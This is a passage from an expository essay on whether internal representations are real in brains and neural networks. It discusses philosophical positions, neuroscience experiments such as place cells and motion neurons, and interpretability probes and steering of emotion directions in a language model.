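# Are Internal Representations Real? The Debate in Cognitive Science and Its Meaning for Neural Networks

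## What an internal representation is, and what it would take for one to be real

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system, and guides what the system does about that thing. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how people and animals see, remember and plan. They describe brain states that stand for objects, places and movements, and try to work out how the brain gets from one state to the next. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted the same style of explanation. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether these states are real and still disagree.

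A standard example from neuroscience is V5, also called MT, an area of the visual cortex in monkeys and humans. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews experiments on such areas. Neurons in V5 fire more when something in view moves in one particular direction. For example, a neuron might fire fastest when a dark spot drifts left and hardly at all when the spot drifts upward. Neuroscientists commonly say that such a neuron represents leftward motion.

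The other example comes from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, for each of 171 emotion words such as "calm" and "desperate". They found that the model's internal numbers formed a distinctive pattern when it processed the stories about desperation, and that the same pattern appeared in quite different documents, at the passages where someone was desperate. They say that the model represents the concept of desperation.

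### Layers, activations, probes and interventions

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and produces a new list. A language model does this for every token (a word or a piece of one), and the last stage gives a probability for each token that might come next. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are that layer's activations. Researchers treat this list, which usually has thousands of numbers, as a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the axes. If *h* is the activation vector and *v* is a direction of length one, then *h* · *v*, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far the activations extend along that direction.

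The "desperate" pattern is a direction in this sense. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations over each story from the fiftieth token on, then over all 1,200 stories about desperation, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Because things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the measurement, they also removed the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral text.

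A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. The simplest kind learns a direction *w* and a constant *b*, and predicts that the property is present if *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero. Sofroniew and colleagues skipped the training and used their averaged directions as probes. In one check, they changed only the number of milligrams in a sentence about taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. The readings shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous, so the probes cannot have been detecting emotional vocabulary alone.

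An intervention is an experimenter's direct change to an internal state, made to see what else changes. Neuroscientists can pass a small current through an electrode. In a network, the experimenter alters the numbers, most often by steering, which replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time and converted its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity's description raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

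### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle and a content, which are easy to confuse. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as the neuron's firing or the activations along the "desperate" direction. The content is what the state is about (desperation) or what it represents as true (that something is moving left). Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, compares this to a written sentence about the colour of roses, which is ink on paper but also has a meaning. A chemist could describe the ink completely without mentioning roses. Similarly, Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation* that a researcher can discuss vehicles without settling which contents they carry, or whether they carry any.

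The word "feature", common in interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), is used for both the vehicle and the content of a representation. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues. Some sentences in the paper use "features" for things inside the network that are connected by weights, and others use it for things in the picture, like a cat's eyes and whiskers. The confusion matters because the two uses go with different research questions. Whether a classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content, while which layer or direction carries the representation is a question about vehicles. An experiment can answer the second question convincingly and still leave the first in doubt. It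 is clearer to use "feature" only for the vehicle.

### Carrying information and being wrong

Content might seem to be nothing more than correlation. The neuron fires when things move left, so it stands for leftward motion. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) gives a precise notion of information that fits this idea. A state carries information that something is the case if the state makes that more probable, so in this example Pr(left | firing) > Pr(left). Suppose the motion is leftward in half of all trials, and the neuron fires in 80% of those trials and in 10% of the rest. Then firing raises the probability of leftward motion from 50% to about 89%.

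Information in this sense is very common. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the age of the tree, and a forester may use them as a record, but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree uses them. Most philosophers therefore require a representation to play some role in the system that contains it, and a neuron can fail to meet this requirement. Cicmil and Krug mention cells in visual cortex that respond consistently to mismatched pairs of images, one for each eye. The viewer gets no coherent impression of depth from these images, so the information the cells carry apparently goes no further.

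The same gap exists in neural networks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may not use information that researchers can decode from its activations. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the point to emotions: an accurate probe establishes that the information is present, but whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the text must be tested separately. The steering results for "blissful" and "hostile" are therefore better evidence of use than any number of accurate probe readings.

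On the usual view, being used is still not enough to make a state a representation, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. In about 11% of the cases when the neuron fires, nothing is moving left. If the firing only carries information, this is not an error, since the firing is good evidence of leftward motion and good evidence is sometimes misleading. But if the firing represents leftward motion, it misrepresents in those cases, because its content is false. Thomson and Piccinini give an example of this kind, in which a state represents a small dark spot moving left when there is no spot or the spot is moving upward.

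People can experience something similar by looking at a waterfall for a long time, after which the rocks beside it seem to drift upward. Cravo, Bernardes and Castelo-Branco (2025), in *Joint contribution of adaptation and neuronal population recruitment to response level*, connect illusions of this kind with adaptation, the drop in a neuron's firing when the same stimulus continues. *Motion Discrimination and the Motion Aftereffect in Mouse Vision* describes the likely cause as an imbalance among neurons that respond to different directions, though it also says that the neural basis has been elusive. Anyone who says the visual system is wrong about the rocks, which are not moving, is claiming more than a correlation between neural activity and motion.

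If the neuron represented whatever sets it off, it could never be wrong. Suppose that all its stray firings come from flickering light. Then firing makes it certain that there is either leftward motion or flicker, and if content goes with the strongest correlation, the neuron represents "leftward motion or flicker," so firing at flicker is no longer a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It threatens any account that bases content only on causes or correlations, since every mistake can be reinterpreted as part of the content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it for machine learning with the case of a horse that, in poor light, triggers the activation dogs normally trigger. One popular response is to give the state a function. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), if a state has the function of representing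 one thing, then activating it for another counts as an error. Theories of content give different accounts of where a state in a brain or a network might get such a function.

Error also matters because it seems to explain behavior. In Shea's examples, a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock, and a rat sets off in the wrong direction because cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, misrepresent where it is. But Shea also finds this puzzling. Whether the rat's cells are right depends on where the rat actually is, and that seems to make no difference to how one cell's firing affects the next. It is therefore not obvious how the cells' being right or wrong could explain what they do.

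### Why scientists need a licence to posit them

For much of the first half of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists tried to explain behaviour without internal representations. They related what an animal does to its present stimuli and its history of reward and punishment. On this account, a rat turns left in a maze because earlier left turns led to food, and the explanation doesn't need a state inside the rat that stands for the food's location. Cognitive science brought such states back from the 1950s onward. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, takes them to be what distinguishes cognitive science from behaviourism.

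The computer did a great deal to make the return respectable. In Shea's example, Babbage's nineteenth-century difference engine, cogs that stand for numbers turn so that the results are correct arithmetic. So a purely physical process can operate on things in a way that fits their meanings. But the analogy doesn't explain where the meanings come from. The cogs stand for numbers because people treat them that way, and nobody inside the brain interprets neurons like this.

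Neuroscientists were already writing about representations of movement in the 1860s, well before the cognitive revolution, as Thomson and Piccinini note. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, find that neuroscientists later argued mostly about what the brain represents and where, and rarely about whether it represents anything. But their use of the term doesn't show that representations are real, and sometimes behavior can be explained without them. For example, a fielder might catch a ball by computing where it will land. Martínez describes an alternative in which the fielder just runs so that the ball appears to move at a constant speed, and no internal state needs to stand for the landing point.

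Representations are in this respect like many other things in science that nobody has seen. A theoretical posit is an entity we believe in because it is part of a well-supported theory. The electron is the standard example. Physicists see tracks and meter readings, and infer that electrons exist because a theory that includes them explains these observations so well. An observable entity is one we can detect without this kind of inference. Someone who finds puddles, for example, has evidence of rain but has not observed it. People disagree about where to draw the line. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen counts something as observable only if the unaided senses can perceive it. Drayson reports that others allow magnifying glasses and stethoscopes but exclude instruments whose output needs interpretation.

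Scientific realism is the view that our best-supported theories are roughly true and that the things they posit exist, including unobservable things like electrons. Empiricists limit belief to what can be observed. Some empiricists have denied that claims about unobservable things are true or false at all. Others, like van Fraassen, accept that these claims are true or false but say that we may use a theory without believing them. Ian Hacking's entity realism instead bases belief in electrons on the fact that experimenters use them as tools.

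Drayson argues that both sides of the debate mostly assume scientific realism. They disagree about whether the best theory of behaviour posits representations. Someone can therefore doubt that representations are real without being an empiricist.

### Three questions and five positions

Thomson and Piccinini divide the question "Are representations real?" into whether the vehicles exist, whether they have content regardless of what anyone says about them, and whether that content explains anything.

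Shea defines a vehicle as a distinct physical item whose causal interactions help to explain behaviour. Even with an exact copy of every activation in a language model, it is difficult to identify the vehicles. An activation space contains infinitely many directions, and being able to compute one of them does not show that the later layers use it as a unit.

Realists take talk of representation literally. Fictionalists regard it as a convenient fiction, like the picture of subatomic particles as tiny planets (Orlandi 2026, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*). Eliminativists want a mature science to drop such talk. The deflationist Frances Egan accepts that the vehicles exist but holds that content about the outside world is a gloss that researchers add for their own purposes. In *Content is pragmatic*, she says that explanation in cognitive science does not strictly need this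 content.

| Position | Do the vehicles exist? | Do they have content as a matter of fact? | Does the content explain anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Yes, because well-supported theories posit them | Yes | Yes: true content helps to explain success, and false content failure |
| Entity realist | Yes, because experimenters can manipulate them | Yes, but belief in them requires no particular theory of content | Left open |
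| Deflationist | Yes | No: researchers assign content about the world to suit their purposes | It is useful to researchers, but not strictly necessary |
| Fictionalist | Internal states exist, but none is literally a representation | No | Only as a useful story |
| Eliminativist | No internal state plays this role | No | No |

Daniel Dennett's view is hard to classify. He holds that a creature has beliefs if treating it as a believer reveals real patterns in its behaviour that exist whether or not anyone notices them. Thomson and Piccinini list this as a grade of antirealism because it makes content a matter of interpretation. Shea considers it realist about what it takes to have beliefs, but reserves the word "realism" for views that are also committed to vehicles, which Dennett's is not.

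## Whether the best explanation of behaviour needs representations

Realists about representations usually believe in them for the same reason that physicists believe in electrons. Their argument is short:

1. We should believe in the things that our best-supported theories posit.
2. Our best-supported theories of cognition posit representations.
3. So we should believe in representations.

Most eliminativists accept premise 1. Their favourite precedent is phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Chemists stopped believing in it once they had a better theory of combustion that left it out, and eliminativists expect psychologists to drop representations in the same way. That expectation only makes sense if theories are our guide to what exists. So the quarrel is mostly about premise 2, and whether explaining what people and animals do really takes states that stand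 for things. (Thomson and Piccinini go another way altogether, since they think neuroscientists have already observed representations in experiments.)

Premise 1 is open to question because successful theories sometimes describe things that nobody believes exist. Physicists predict how real gases behave by describing an ideal gas, and biologists use models of infinitely large populations. Hochstein uses these examples in *When Naturalisms Collide* to explain why "ontological naturalists" want more than a successful theory. They also want to see how representations could arise from ordinary physical and causal ingredients. "Methodological naturalists" think the success of a theory should come first. Newton's critics found a force that acts at a distance suspiciously occult, and Newton himself was uneasy about it, but physicists accepted the force because his theory worked. Hochstein thinks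 each camp needs the other's assumptions. On either view, the use of the word "representation" in a successful theory is weak evidence that representations exist. We also need to know whether the theory would explain less if the states it describes didn't stand for anything.

### The job a representation has to do

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who posits representations must explain how a physical state serves as a representation in the system that contains it. He calls this the job description challenge. Ward (2026) points out that this is a different question from what gives a representation its particular content. A philosopher could have a good theory of why a state is about flies rather than frogs without having shown that the state serves as a representation.

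Ramsey thinks many of the states that neuroscientists call representations fail the challenge. He calls these states receptors. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, gives as examples cells in visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. In each case something outside regularly causes the state, and the state causes something else. But a rifle's firing pin fits that description too. It moves when a finger pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the cartridge, yet nobody thinks the pin represents the finger. Ramsey concludes that receptors, like the pin, only relay causes and don't represent anything.

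He contrasts them with maps and models, using imaginary cars that have to get round an S-shaped track. One car has rods sticking out of it. When a wall pushes a rod in, the steering wheel turns the other way. Another car has a groove inside it, and a rudder that moves along the groove as the car drives. The front wheels point the way the rudder points. To explain how the second car gets round, we have to mention that the groove has the same shape as the track. The groove stands in for the track, and it can be wrong. If someone moved the walls overnight, the car with the groove would crash, though the car with the rods would still get round.

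Ramsey finds one other respectable use of the notion of representation in theories that treat the mind as a classical computer. Suppose a machine multiplies by adding repeatedly. Part of it must be an adder, and that part counts as an adder only if its input and output states stand for numbers.

Ramsey concludes that the older computational theories of the mind do posit representations, while many newer theories in neuroscience and connectionism (the modelling of cognition with artificial neural networks) only appear to. Proponents of the newer theories talk about representations constantly, but their theories would work just as well with relays. He considers it an open empirical question whether brains use representations. If the newer theories turn out to be right, premise 2 is in doubt, and cognitive science has moved much closer to behaviourism than most of its practitioners realise.

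The distinction between relays and maps may be less clear than the example of the cars suggests. Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that some receptors have everything that supposedly makes a map a representation. If so, either some relays represent or maps must do something more to count as representations.

### Place cells and the use of a map

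Shea counts more things as representations than Ramsey does. He thinks a correlation can be enough for representation, provided the system uses it to perform one of its functions. For him, an outcome is a function if the system produces it robustly, from a range of starting points and despite obstacles, and some process has made the system tend to produce it. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's helping the organism to stay alive. For instance, a child tries out ways of clapping and keeps doing whatever makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile is then a function of the clapping, regardless of what hands evolved to do. The firing pin doesn't qualify, because it produces one effect from one cause, so its behaviour has no variety that a representation could help explain.

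Shea argues that this combination arises for a reason. Learning and selection favour outcomes that a system can reach reliably, and a good way to do that is to compute with internal states that correspond to the relevant parts of the world.

His best example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires only when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure, such as the top right corner or halfway down the left side. From the cells' combined activity, a researcher can work out quite accurately where the rat is. The rat could use this correlation too, for example to learn that pressing a lever in the top right corner produces food.

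As described so far, the cells are only a set of receptors. They don't form a map in the brain, since neighbouring cells needn't stand for neighbouring places. But cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and this matters when the rat is resting, because the cells then fire in sequences that match routes through the enclosure. Some sequences repeat a route the rat has taken. Others match a route it is about to take, often towards a place where it has found food before or has just seen someone leave some.

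Suppose cell A stands for where the rat is and cell D for where the food is. Activity might run from A to B to D, or from A to C to E to D. If the rat takes the route with the shorter sequence, it will usually get to the food by a short path, because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. Shea calls this a structural correspondence. There is a function *f* that assigns a place to each cell, and for any two cells *v*₁ and *v*₂:

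*v*₁ and *v*₂ activate each other if and only if *f*(*v*₁) is near *f*(*v*₂).

The step from one cell to the next therefore represents that two places are near each other. This seems to pass even Ramsey's test, since the sequence works like the groove in the car. But Shea admits to simplifying. The evidence suggests that rats plan with these sequences, but he only supposes that they pick the shortest one. The search also probably runs through many routes in parallel.

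A sceptic might say that we could in principle explain everything the rat does by describing how one cell's firing causes another's. Shea agrees that such a description always exists. He gives the example of the Moniac, a machine that models the British economy with tanks of water, where the flow depends only on the physical properties of the water and the pipework. But a complete account of the cells wouldn't explain why the rat gets to the food from so many different starting points. That is a fact about the rat and its surroundings, and explaining it requires a relation between the cells and those surroundings. Egan accepts the vehicles but regards such content as something researchers add. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, thinks that such halfway positions either misdescribe what scientists do or collapse into realism or eliminativism.

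Shea also describes what we should find if representations are real physical states. In a visual system that first registers the colour and movement of small patches and then works out how whole surfaces are moving, a mistake about one patch should lead to a mistake about the surface. If the system has no feedback, a mistake about the surface should not affect how it registers the patches. Learning should also be piecemeal, so that a rat exploring a new enclosure learns one location at a time. If talk of representation only summarised behaviour, we would have no particular reason to expect either pattern.

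### The disjunction problem

All of this requires a state to have a fairly definite content. The disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous, makes it hard to say what that content is. The neuron that fired at both leftward motion and flickering light was one case. In the usual example, someone sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow", and the problem is to explain why this is a mistake.

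Picking the strongest correlation doesn't help, since a disjunction is never less probable than any of its parts. This approach also favours things close to the state in the causal chain, because a visual state, for example, correlates better with the light on the retina than with the object in view. Sometimes a weak correlation is the one that matters, since an animal may do well to run from a noise that only occasionally means a predator.

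Philosophers who explain content by information must also say which correlation determines it. Fodor suggested that errors depend on the correct cases. Horses can trigger the thought "cow" only because cows do, but cows would still trigger it even if horses never did. Critics object that it is hard to explain why the dependence runs this way without assuming that the thought is already about cows.

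Fred Dretske instead used learning to explain what an internal state represents. Suppose an animal finds a peanut on its right whenever a light comes on, and learns to reach to the right when it sees the light. The light may also correlate with other things, such as the experimenter's hand on a switch, but the animal kept reaching because of the peanut. So the internal state that the light now produces means that there is a peanut on the right, and it is false when there isn't one. Shea notes that this account covers only learning by reward.

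Teleosemantics generalises the idea by tying content to function. In Ruth Millikan's version, content depends on the part of the system that uses the representation, which she calls its consumer. A honeybee that has found nectar dances for the other bees, and the angle and duration of the dance vary with the nectar's location. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send the others 400 metres in the direction of the sun. Flying there helped earlier colonies survive when, and because, there was nectar at that spot. The dance therefore means that there is nectar there, even on a day when somebody has removed the flowers. It doesn't mean "nectar or no nectar", because the trips that found no nectar don't explain why bees still dance.

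The bees are an unusually easy case, because it is obvious which bee is the consumer. In a brain, signals run forwards, backwards and sideways, and it is often unclear which part uses a given state. Learning is also a problem. Someone who hears a loon a few times will come to recognise its song, but the brain's general ability to pick up patterns of sound didn't evolve to track loons, so its evolutionary function doesn't determine whether the new state is about loons, one particular loon or just the sound. Shea avoids the search for consumers by asking what the whole system achieves, and he holds that learning can create functions directly. He doesn't claim that this always yields one precise content, and he thinks some indeterminacy is harmless.

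On a structural theory, a state gets its content from its place in a larger pattern. When a place cell fires in a resting rat, it can still stand for the top right corner, because its links to the other cells haven't changed. The cause of this particular firing is irrelevant, which is what we want from an answer to Fodor. Unfortunately, correspondences are too easy to find. If a relation can be any list of pairs, then however we pair any four states with any four macaques, some relation among the states will mirror which macaque dominates which.

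Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches height. But there is no sign that any monkey uses this relation. Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if the system is sensitive to the relation among its own states and performs its functions because that relation matches something in the world. The rat's cells meet this condition. The structural theory thus depends on functions almost as much as teleosemantics does.

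These functions depend on history. In the Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy walks and talks like the original, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no thoughts and never will, however long he lives. Many people find this absurd, since we could predict his behaviour just as well as the original's.

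Shea concedes less. He argues that we use representations to explain how a system succeeds or fails, and when Swampman is first created, nothing counts as success for him, so his states have no content yet. But as soon as he starts learning from feedback and keeping himself alive, he acquires functions and his states begin to represent. The theory covers simple representations like the rat's, not beliefs or conscious thoughts. It's still odd that two identical brains in identical rooms could differ in what they represent. Ramsey complains that discussions of swamp-men have been of little use to scientists, and for working neuroscience he is surely right. But the case is important because it shows that if history helps to fix content, then content is not one of the moment-to-moment causes of neural activity.

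### Explaining behaviour without representations

The best-known argument against premise 2 comes from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who in 1995 discussed the governor James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. A naive engineer might solve this problem with a list of instructions: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it, and repeat. A device that works like this needs something to stand for the current speed and something to stand for the difference between the current and desired speeds.

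Watt's governor regulates the engine's speed without following any such list. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the valve through a linkage. Less steam gets through, so the engine slows down. When it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

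At a steady speed the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and Ω is how fast the spindle turns, in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute, 60° at 60 and 69° at 70. When the speed changes, the angle doesn't jump to its new value. The speed affects how the angle is changing, and through the valve the angle affects how the speed is changing, all at the same time. Van Gelder thought that equations for this mutual influence explain everything about the governor, and that calling the angle a representation of the speed adds nothing. He suggested that cognition might work in the same way.

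William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve opens or closes accordingly. Tonneau suspects that the two were using different notions of representation, and this seems right. If a state only has to carry information that a system uses, the angle is a representation. By Ramsey's standard, the arms are a relay, like the firing pin. Either way, the governor responds only to the engine's current speed, so it is a poor guide to how an animal might deal with something that isn't there.

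The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar case by building robots at MIT. They had no central map, but several layers of control, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the offices. Brooks advised letting the world serve as its own model, because a robot that can look at the desk again doesn't need to store the desk's location.

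Anthony Chemero wants psychologists to explain human behaviour with equations like the governor's. A favourite example is about wagging both index fingers. If you wag them alternately and speed up, at some point they will switch to moving in step, whether you like it or not. Let φ be how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. A standard model is

dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ,

where the ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers go faster. Moving in step (φ = 0) is always stable. Alternating (φ = π) is stable only while *b*/*a* is above 1/4, so below that value the slightest disturbance makes the fingers switch. The model predicts the switch without mentioning representations. Critics reply that it describes the movement and leaves open what in the nervous system produces it, which might still include representations.

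Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object more directly that neurons are like tree rings, which covary with the tree's age but have no content that could be true or false. They think that having a function doesn't supply content either, since a heart that fails to pump isn't doing what it is for, but it isn't false. They accept that people who have learned a language have thoughts with content, but deny that simpler minds do. This is one place where eliminativists ask for more than premise 1 does, because they object that nobody has shown how covariation could become content, however well the theories predict.

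Shea would say that functions, internal processing and relations to the world are together enough for content. The comparison with the heart is also a weaker objection than it seems. If we know which place a rat's cells wrongly represent, we can predict which way the rat will set off, whereas knowing that a heart has failed tells us only that blood isn't moving.

### When the object is absent

The strongest evidence for premise 2 comes from tasks that depend on something absent, which the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call "representation-hungry". In experiments from the late 1980s, Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic had monkeys stare at a central spot while a light flashed briefly somewhere around it. After a few seconds' wait, the monkeys had to look at where the light had been. Some cells in the prefrontal cortex kept firing during the wait, and which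 cells did so depended on where the light had been. When a monkey looked in the wrong place, this firing had often faded. The monkeys couldn't solve the task by following Brooks's advice and looking again, because the screen no longer showed the light.

An opponent could reply that this is just an effect that outlasts its cause. The arms of a governor with a rusty hinge would also stay up for a while after the engine slowed, and nobody would say the governor had a memory. So it matters whether the lasting state is tied to one response. Ward counts states that direct behaviour as representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours. In a later version of the monkey experiment, the animals had to look away from where the light had been. The activity of most of the cells that fired during the wait still correlated with the position of the light, not with the movement the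 monkey was about to make. It is hard to describe what these cells contribute without saying what they stand for.

Errors of perception also suggest that the best explanation of behaviour needs representations. After someone watches a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. The rocks aren't moving, so the world can't be serving as its own model. A dynamical account could describe how tired neurons produce the illusion, but we would still want to know why people report upward motion in particular. The obvious answer is that the neurons that are now relatively active normally indicate upward motion.

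None of this shows that all intelligent behaviour needs representations. Wagging one's fingers may well not need them. Premise 2 is best assessed separately for each ability, and it looks much more plausible for remembering and planning than for skills that involve constant contact with the objects concerned.

### Whether each content has its own part of the brain

Even where explaining behaviour requires representations, they may not take the form philosophers expect. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston accepts much of Shea's theory but rejects the assumption that separate parts of the brain carry different contents and pass results to one another.

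His main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys saw a cloud of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, they judged either which way most of the dots were moving or which colour was more common, and answered by looking left or right. The researchers recorded from many cells in the prefrontal cortex. Most cells responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, so there was no distinct group of motion cells.

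The researchers therefore treated the firing rates of the whole population as a vector, like the activations of a network layer. They used principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which such vectors vary most. Within the space spanned by the first twelve, they identified one direction each that correlated with motion, colour, the cue and the choice. Motion and colour both shifted the population's activity in both tasks, but only the feature the monkey had to judge pushed it along the choice direction.

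To see how this could happen, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on the same task and gave it short pulses of motion or colour. In the motion task, a pulse of motion moved the network's activity to a new point on the way to a decision, where it stayed. After a pulse of colour, the activity drifted back to where it had been.

Shea reads this as a process with separate steps. One vehicle represents the cue, another represents motion and colour together, and the brain turns these into a signal for left or right. Burnston asks why we should count the vehicles this way, when we could just as well count two for motion and colour, or one for all three. We also can't put the steps in order, because the population always has some position along every direction, so it never represents the motion without having started on the choice.

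He finds the same problem in research on economic decisions. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, seem to represent the value of the option a monkey chooses, and one theory treats this as a separate step after the brain has valued each option. But Hunt and colleagues found that the link between these cells' activity and the chosen value disappeared once they accounted for how quickly activity built up across the population. Rich and Wallis found that the population alternated between representing the values of the two options. It switched more often when the values were close, and the monkeys then took longer to decide. This looks more like wavering between the options than a calculation in stages.

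The finding that most single cells respond to a mixture of things supports a stronger argument than the population analysis does. The analysis takes the whole population as its input, so it would describe the whole population whether or not the brain has separable parts.

Burnston remains a limited realist. He says motion and colour have distinct vehicles if they have distinct effects on how the population changes and those effects help the animal do its task. The vehicles can then share all their cells. In the terms used for artificial networks, they are directions in a space of activity. He defends this only for contents that stay close to what is happening around the animal, and leaves open whether the brain has anything like the contents of sentences.

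### What researchers mean by the word

Premise 2 is partly a claim about the content of scientists' theories, so it helps to know what scientists mean by "representation". Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers on this in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to researchers in the United States, and also advertised online. The analysis covers the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among the 736 people who completed the survey.

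Each participant read four short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responds to pictures of faces or other things. They then rated six ways of describing the response, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three imply that the activity stands for something (it represents the faces, is about them or identifies them). Two are purely causal (it responds to the faces or processes them). The sixth is that the activity carries information about the faces.

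A very large majority of the scientists said that cognition involves representations, but the scientists were much less sure when given specific examples. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity described to them represented faces, and they preferred to say that it responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them. The answers clustered around the middle of the scale, so the neutral average did not come from two groups with opposite views.

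Favela and Machery also varied the details to see what would change people's minds:

- It made very little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.
- Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses. For neuroscientists there was no clear effect.
- Being told that a wider network uses the response made nobody detectably more willing to call it a representation.
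- When an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant.

The last result is awkward for realists, because nearly all philosophers think that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept is imprecise and may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. They suggest that scientists should either sharpen the concept or give it up. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), they added that the vagueness may be useful, as it may be with "gene", because it lets researchers in different fields talk to one another.

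On a more charitable reading of the results, the participants wanted to know more before deciding. The descriptions were mostly of receptors, and if Ramsey is right, a response to faces doesn't amount to a representation of them, so "neither agree nor disagree" was a sensible answer. But this doesn't explain why telling participants that other parts of the brain use the response made no difference, unless they also wanted to know what the person went on to do.

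Other critics doubt that the survey measured the right thing. Richmond (2023), commenting on the survey, argues that a concept can be useful to scientists even if it doesn't separate brain activity that represents something from brain activity that doesn't. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, is uneasy about calling the wide use of a word an "ism" when it isn't clear what its users are committed to. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, the neuroscientist John Krakauer said that "representation" has two meanings. One is the mental representation that people lose in Alzheimer's disease, which he thinks nobody can seriously doubt. The other is any activity in neurons that correlates with a stimulus. The philosopher Rosa Cao saw no harm in the second use, as long as nobody presents it as an explanation of the first.

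So scientists' widespread talk of representations is weak support for premise 2. A neuroscientist who writes that an area "represents faces" could often write "responds to faces" without losing anything. The same change is harder to make when explaining how a resting rat plans its route, because the cells are firing for places where the rat isn't.

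## Whether experiments have observed or manipulated representations

The arguments so far have been about whether theories that posit representations explain behaviour better than their rivals. Some philosophers think neuroscientists have better evidence. They say experimenters have recorded representations with electrodes and altered them with electric currents and light, so we have the same reason to believe in representations as in neurons. If they are right, we can believe in representations without first deciding which theory of behaviour is best.

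### Spraying electrons

The idea goes back to Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983), which describes an experiment that a friend told him about. Physicists were looking for a quark outside any larger particle. They suspended a small niobium ball in a magnetic field and gradually changed its electric charge. Normally the charge would pass from negative to positive at exactly zero. If it did so at a third of an electron's charge instead, there had to be a loose quark on the ball. The physicists sprayed the ball with electrons to lower its charge and with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, to raise it. Hacking says he has been a realist ever since, because "if you can spray them then they are real".

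The physicists never saw an electron. They were using electrons to look for something else, not to find out whether electrons exist. Hacking thinks this use is a better reason to believe in electrons than the usual inference from tracks and meter readings, which another theory might explain just as well. Someone who builds an electron gun already relies on electrons when designing it, and Sidzińska emphasizes this order of events in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*.

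Hacking's main example is PEGGY II, a machine that fired electrons with their spins lined up so that physicists could study one way the weak nuclear force acts. Its designers relied on what Hacking calls "home truths", simple facts about electrons such as their charge, mass and spin. They also relied on a crystal, gallium arsenide, whose effect on spin had been discovered by accident in an unrelated experiment. Hacking wrote in 1982 that the machine would keep working even if physicists had to radically revise quantum electrodynamics, their theory of the electron.

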